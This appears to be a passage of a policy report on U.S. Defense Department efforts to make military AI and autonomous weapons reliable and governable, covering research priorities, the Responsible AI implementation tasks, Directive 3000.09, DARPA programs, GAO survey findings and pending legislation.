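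In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, wants the DoD to accept more risk but modernize testing rather than eliminate it. Steckler warns that "gutting" the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI, because they will not use systems they do not trust.

The case for early use is strongest when failures are easy to see and do little harm, as with reconnaissance or supply drones. For software that chooses targets, the DoD could get much of the same information by running it on real missions without authority to fire. Investigators would then compare its choices with what was really there. This would expose the software to real weather, civilians and decoys, and a wrong label would not kill anyone. These trials would not show how crews behave once they start to rely on the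 software, so testers would have to study that separately, in exercises where some of its recommendations are deliberately wrong.

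## What the DoD set out to research and what it delivered

Running targeting software on real missions without letting it fire would be research as much as testing. Safe autonomy has been an official DoD research priority since 2011. The department has restated that priority several times but has rarely set a numerical target for judging whether researchers had achieved it.

### From "all environments" to "well-defined uses"

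In April 2011, Defense Secretary Robert Gates named seven science and technology priorities for the 2013 to 2017 budgets. One was autonomy, meaning systems that "reliably and safely accomplish complex tasks, in all environments." No researcher could show that a system met that standard, because an enemy can always create conditions that testers have not tried.

A DoD working group on testing turned the priority into a research plan in its *Technology Investment Strategy 2015–2018*. The plan had five goals:

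- better methods for writing and analyzing requirements
- designs that produce evidence of correctness while engineers build them
- evidence that accumulates from early research through operational testing
- ways to predict and recover from bad behavior while a system is running
- structured arguments that an autonomous system is safe

Work on recovery at run time has probably advanced the most, since monitors have flown on the X-62A and XQ-58A. The DoD's 2025 guidance for testers includes structured safety arguments. Requirements remain the weakest area, since target recognition has no complete specification.

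In its 2018 AI strategy, summarized publicly in February 2019, the DoD promised to fund research into AI systems with "a lower risk of accidents" and "less unexpected behavior." The strategy also covered resistance to hacking and deception, and the effects that can emerge when several AI systems interact. The public summary gave no existing accident rate and no target, so readers could not tell how much the DoD intended to reduce the risk.

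Measuring an improvement would also take many accidents or a great deal of use. Suppose a type of drone has three accidents in its first 10,000 flight hours and one in the next 10,000. If its accident rate had not changed, each of the four accidents would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the second period would have one or none of them 31 percent of the time.

In February 2020 the DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI, two of which are engineering requirements. One of these, "reliable", means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. This is a far more modest goal than the "all environments" of 2011, and testers can check whether it has been met. The results apply only to the tested uses, so a network that passed its tests in open desert would need new tests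 before it was used over a town.

The "Governable" principle comes close to defining fail-safe design. Engineers must build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Disengaging is not always safe, as the missile defense battery shows, and the principle does not specify what state the system should then enter.

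### The 64 tasks of 2022

A May 2021 memorandum from the deputy secretary of defense set out six Responsible AI tenets for putting the principles into practice. In 2022 the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided the work into 64 lines of effort, including tools, training, governance and test methods, and assigned each to a DoD organization. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the DoD expected this work to speed up the use of AI, because troops adopt systems more readily when they trust them.

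By April 2026, the DoD had completed 35 of the 64 tasks, or 55 percent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the DoD's goals of 56 percent by fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026. Meeting the 2026 goal would require finishing 54 tasks by the end of September. At the average pace since June 2022, the DoD would finish the last task in about mid-2029, although the tasks differ in size and the early ones may have been easier.

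Completing every task would be little evidence that the DoD's AI is safe. Bureaucracy Times reports that the DoD's AI office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether the department was putting Responsible AI into practice. One of the first tasks the DoD completed was appointing a responsible official in each organization, which is useful but doesn't measure how often a target recognition system mislabels a bus.

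The office in charge has also changed repeatedly. The DoD created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and replaced it in 2022 with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO's head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the DoD put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office. That official also oversees the minimum risk and reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons, so the move could bring the office's work and that oversight closer together. It also puts an extra layer of management between the office and the department's leaders.

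### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and makes speed the main goal. It sets new development timelines and directs the DoD to measure how AI affects missions. Hegseth also ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The dispute with Anthropic followed within weeks.

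The strategy also changes the emphasis of "Responsible AI". GAO reports that the term now includes using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and that "objectivity" has become a primary criterion for buying a model. Neither has much to do with reliability; for example, removing usage restrictions doesn't necessarily make a model better at distinguishing a truck from a bus.

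Measuring a tool's effect on missions could still help safety if the measurements include wrongful strikes and false alarms. If they include only speed and the number of targets hit, a tool could score well by producing more targets than its reviewers can check.

### What NSPM-11 ordered

The White House's June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 made reliability a stated research priority again. It orders agencies to prioritize research and development on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

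The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behavior from the inside so that it pursues chosen objectives. Training a munition's network to avoid crowded streets makes the munition more steerable because it changes the network's own choices, while an abort switch makes it more controllable by letting an operator stop it from outside. Steering would be valuable when no operator can reach the weapon, but it is harder to verify, since a network that avoids crowds in training may not avoid them in a new town.

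A steerable model can be unsafe. The definition of "steerable" leaves the objectives open, so it would include a model that anyone with access could steer toward any objective. Engineers would still need to control who may set the objectives, and to separate that authority from the mission software.

The research order sets no budget, deadline or measure of success. Several related orders do have deadlines:

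| What the memorandum ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An updated Directive 3000.09, with a review every year | September 3, 2026 |
| A roadmap for computing resources, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money | September 3, 2026 |
| A joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | October 3, 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security | October 3, 2026 |

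There is no public confirmation that the agencies met any of these deadlines. Even if they finished the test methods, the methods could remain secret, because the agencies have to submit them to two White House officials for review but need to publish them only "where appropriate."

The deadline for the test range applies only to the roadmap. Even if officials delivered the roadmap on time, engineers would have nowhere new to test until Congress paid for the range and someone built it.

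### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

The DoD does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished a draft, issued one internally or missed the date. The 2023 text is therefore still the only public guide to what the department requires.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This suits a weapon that changes every few years, but if developers retrain a network every month, twelve small changes could add up to a very different weapon without any one of them requiring a review. A better rule might compare each version with the last one that senior officials approved and limit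 how much its measured error rates can change.

Critics worry that the revision will weaken existing checks. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the DoD would protect American troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less concerned. He told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the existing text can adapt to new technology, and that the military will want its weapons to be reliable. He is right that no commander wants a munition that misses. But a munition can work reliably and still destroy a civilian airport's radar, and a commander notices a wrongful hit less easily than a miss.

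A DoD official told the same publication that under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop." The directive's public text is less strict than this statement suggests. It does not require a human operator in the loop, since it also allows autonomous weapons.

It is also hard to tell how much the current review has accomplished. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. The DoD has since said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A legislative provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database would make waivers easier to track, because it requires the DoD to tell Congress about each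 one within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

### Which programs address which problems

DARPA and the military's laboratories have worked on most of the safety problems named in the strategies. The table lists the main public programs and compares them with Auto GCAS, the system that steers fighter jets away from the ground to prevent crashes.

| Safety problem | Program | Known funding | Did the results reach a fielded system? |
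|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground | Auto GCAS, on F-16s since 2014 | Unclear | Yes, but it contains no machine learning |
| Users cannot tell why a model gave an answer | Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021 | Unclear | It produced public software tools; use in a weapon is unconfirmed |
| A learned controller leaves its safe limits | Assured Autonomy, from 2018 | Unclear | Demonstrations on test vehicles |
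| Pilots do not know when to trust AI in air combat | Air Combat Evolution, from 2019 | Unclear | Flights on the X-62A test aircraft |
| An enemy deceives a model | GARD, from 2019 | Unclear | Public testing tools |
| Nobody knows how vulnerable battlefield AI is | SABER, first awards in 2026 | $8.6 million in two known awards | No published results |
| Test scores do not predict behavior in new cases | AI Quantified, from 2024 | Unclear | Early tools, but no known guarantee for a military system |
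| Testers cannot measure how ethically difficult a mission is | ASIMOV, from 2024 | About $22 million requested for 2025 | No known use in a fielded system |

DARPA reports its spending by year, across several budget lines, and seldom announces a total for one program, so "unclear" does not mean that the programs were cheap.

Auto GCAS, the clearest success, solved a problem with measurable limits, and engineers could test its one maneuver thousands of times. It still took decades to reach the fleet. Several of the AI programs are less than three years old, so their lack of a fielded result is not yet evidence of failure. The same lack counts more against the older programs, although a weapon program can adopt public tools without announcing it.

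A tool for finding errors helps only if the weapon developer's contract requires someone to use it and allows time to fix the errors it finds. None of these programs can impose those terms.

### ASIMOV

Researchers in DARPA's program Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) are trying to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. The program does not build weapons or give machines moral judgment. It shares its name with Isaac Asimov, whose stories explore how simple ethical rules for robots fail.

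In late 2024 DARPA announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Their benchmarks are supposed to follow the 2022 pathway and its five ethical principles. The researchers planned to simulate many variations of a scenario, because a small change can alter the right decision.

A munition might be sent to destroy a truck that carries rockets. In the easiest version of this scenario, the truck is alone in a desert. The researchers could then add a farmhouse 200 meters away, a driver who may be a civilian, and finally a crowd. If experts rated these versions 1, 3, 6 and 9 for difficulty, and the munition made acceptable decisions only up to 3, its commander would have a reason not to send it near crowds. An average score over all four versions would be less useful because it would not show where the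 munition fails.

The benchmark's weak point is its answer key, which treats the majority's answer as correct even when experts disagree. Suppose ten experienced officers consider the version with the unidentified driver, and six would hold fire while four would attack. A system that holds fire gets full marks, and the score doesn't show that four officers disagreed. The benchmark could record the split and treat such cases as ones for a person to decide. It would then measure whether a system recognizes a hard case, which may matter more than whether it picks the majority's answer.

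Testers would also need to withhold some scenarios from developers, as with any published test. No benchmark can correct false data. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a system with excellent judgment may still conclude that attacking it is easy to justify.

DARPA does not appear to have published a finished ASIMOV benchmark. If the program succeeds, its first practical use will probably be deciding which missions not to assign to autonomous weapons.

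### Reliability spending and the $54 billion request

The DoD has no single budget line for AI reliability. Universities, DARPA, the services' laboratories and individual weapon programs all do some of the work, much of it within larger contracts. Total spending could therefore be far higher than the combined budgets of programs with "safety" or "assurance" in their descriptions.

Spending on autonomous weapons is easier to see. The DoD requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over its effort to field cheap drones in large numbers. The comparison with known research funding is stark:

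| Item | Amount | Share of $54 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SABER's two known awards | $8.6 million | 0.016% |
| ASIMOV's request for 2025 | About $22 million | 0.04% |
| 2,995 live trials with a $100,000 munition | $300 million | 0.55% |
| DARPA's AI Next campaign, announced in 2018 | More than $2 billion over several years | About 4% |

AI Next covered DARPA's AI research in general, much of it unrelated to safety. Even if DARPA had spent all of the announced $2 billion on reliability, that would equal about two weeks of spending if the drone request were spread evenly over a year.

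These figures don't fairly measure how much the DoD values reliability, because building thousands of drones costs more than studying them, and some of the $54 billion would presumably pay for testing. Congress may also approve a different amount. But the comparison shows that lack of money need not be the obstacle. Half a percent of the request would pay for enough live trials to support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for one munition, if no trial failed.

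The projected savings from cutting test staff are of a similar size. Hegseth's memorandum reduced the operational test office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. It projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

The organizations that buy drones are changing too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

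*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and that the command should begin operating by October 1. The milestones in the article concern guidance, robotics careers, legal authorities and the nomination. None concerns safety testing, although the command's fuller plans may include it.

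A single headquarters could make safety easier by requiring the same abort function, interface and incident reports on every drone, but it could also buy the same flawed software for all of them. If that software mistakes a common type of bus for a military truck, every drone in the fleet can make the same error, a common-cause failure that would have stayed local if the drones ran different software.

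### What GAO learned from ten projects

For its October 2026 report on how DoD organizations apply the Responsible AI guidance, GAO surveyed ten of them about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks on its own.

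The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The main answers were:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks of using the system in operations? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none do |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

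All ten organizations had taken at least one step toward governing their project. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

The six projects with identified risks may be the better-run ones. Every weapon has operational risks, so an office that has found some has at least looked for them. The four projects that reported none could have harmless software or an incomplete hazard analysis, and their answers don't show which.

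The four projects whose requirements matched no tenet are more worrying, because contractors build what the requirements specify. If no requirement specifies an abort function or a log of wrong labels, a company has little reason to include one, and adding it later costs more. The tenets are broad, though, and a project could have good safety requirements that its staff did not connect to any tenet.

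"Don't know" is a bad answer to the question about monitoring. To detect that a network's error rate has risen because snow has fallen or the enemy has adopted a new truck, someone has to compare its labels with what was really there. An office that does not know who will do this has probably not assigned or funded the work, though the person who filled in the survey may not have been the one who knew.

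Respondents also described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, which many weapons programs use. The Air Force reported that suppliers of proprietary models disclosed too little about their data and algorithms. Without access to the training data, engineers can't check whether it includes particular objects, such as buses.

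### What ten answers cannot show

The AI office had records of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The ten projects GAO reviewed make up less than 3 percent of the recorded projects, and GAO warned that its results do not generalize to the rest.

Even if GAO had drawn its ten projects at random, the share of all projects with identified risks could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The range would be 12 to 74 percent for projects with no matching requirements and 7 to 65 percent for projects whose teams were unsure about monitoring. GAO did not draw a random sample, so even these ranges understate the uncertainty. Taking one project from each organization also gives Cyber Command the same weight as the Army, regardless of how many projects each has.

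The totals do not show how many projects had both problems. The three projects that were unsure of monitoring could all be among the four without matching requirements, which would suggest that a few projects were badly neglected. If none of them were, seven of the ten projects would have one of the two problems.

The survey also measured what officials reported rather than how the systems behave, and it included no error rates or accident counts. Officials answered before the January 2026 strategy and the war with Iran, so their answers cannot show how either affected the work.

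### Three of ten oversight posts

GAO's findings about the oversight offices are firmer because they describe the offices themselves and don't depend on a sample. In 2023 the DoD authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three were filled. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during its reorganization.

Three people cannot review 378 projects in any depth. If each worked 220 days a year on nothing else, they would have less than two days per project. The division's job is to provide guidance and tools, and the organizations that own the projects are supposed to do the detailed work. But respondents told GAO that more access to this expertise would help them.

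The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organizations said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble learning what others had done. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO found that it had no charter and could lapse again.

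GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The DoD agreed to both but had carried out neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR. Earlier recommendations on the AI workforce are also still open, including one from GAO that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce. In response, the DoD said in 2024 that it would assign job codes by September 2026 but needed more money to finish, according to GAO's record of that recommendation.

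### Is delay the greater risk?

Hegseth has argued directly for accepting weaker assurance. In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, he called military AI a race in which the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." He also called staffing and committee cycles that take months or years "unacceptable."

There is a serious argument for this. If an enemy's drones improve every month, a defensive system that arrives a year late may protect nobody. The harm from delay is easy to overlook because no investigator counts the soldiers a missing system would have saved. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date in six months and that the US has to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce.

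Whether delay is worse depends on quantities that the speech did not supply. Let c be the harm done by each month without the system, t the length of a test in months, d the probability that the test would find and fix a serious defect, and L the harm that the defect would otherwise do. Testing first does less harm when

d × L > c × t.

Suppose testing an air-defense drone delays its use by three months, two people die each month because of the delay, and the test has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious defect. If the defect would kill 20 people, testing saves two lives on average but loses six, so the army should field the drone at once. If the same software runs on the whole fleet and the defect would kill 200, testing saves 20 lives on average, so the army should wait.

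The DoD can reduce L by monitoring systems after deployment, which makes early fielding safer because a defect does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Barriers, time limits and a working abort function also reduce L. Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest for systems with these protections and weakest for the three projects in GAO's survey whose officials did not know whether anyone would monitor them. Cutting the staff who estimate d also makes it harder to know whether the argument applies.

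Critics answer that moving fast without considering the consequences is also dangerous. Gallego told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill makes killing easier, and therefore makes going to war easier. This objection would apply even to software that never made a mistake, so reliability research can't resolve it.

Assurance can also be defended as serving Hegseth's goal of faster adoption. The 2022 pathway treated it as a way to speed adoption, on the grounds that troops hesitate to use what they do not trust. The Patriot missile system offers some support for this. In Hawley's view, new firing restrictions effectively took it out of combat after it shot down a second friendly aircraft. Saving a few months before fielding would help little if one bad accident grounded a whole fleet. But the DoD has not shown that its Responsible AI work sped up adoption, and that would be hard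 to show with 29 tasks unfinished.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress could make some of these safeguards law through the annual defense bill. The House committee's version would extend the directive to targeting software, while the Senate's focuses on limits and reporting. As NOTUS described it in June, the Senate version would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to track people or groups in the United States whom the Constitution protects. It would let AI help plan attacks only with "appropriate levels of human judgment."

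The bill does not define that judgment. An officer who approves a target every 86 seconds from a summary might meet the requirement, as might one who spends an hour with the original images. A rule requiring reviewers to see evidence independent of the model would be easier to check.

The Senate text would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so a defense secretary could no longer change them without Congress. It would require the DoD to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests. Those reports could matter more than the restrictions, because they would provide the accident figures that the 2018 strategy lacked. But if the definition of an incident covers crashes and leaves out strikes on wrongly identified targets, the reports will miss the most serious errors.

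The House and Senate still have to agree on one text, so either chamber's clauses may change or disappear.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, or JSP 936, in November 2024. It is a directive for AI across British defense, including software that only advises people. By contrast, the American Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and the American tenets come from a memorandum, which Czyz distinguishes from a formal department instruction.

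The British rules cover a system from the first plan to retirement. A command tool like Maven would therefore fall under them from the start, without a debate over whether it counts as a weapon. Each major defense organization must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI, and projects with greater ethical risks go to more senior decision-makers.

The drawback of JSP 936 is that one set of rules has to suit both a missile and a program that sorts maintenance records. If the ministry assesses both with equal care, its few specialists will spend much of their time on the sorting program. JSP 936 also gives engineers no new way to verify a neural network. A named officer can make sure somebody monitors the network's errors, but still has to decide how many are acceptable.
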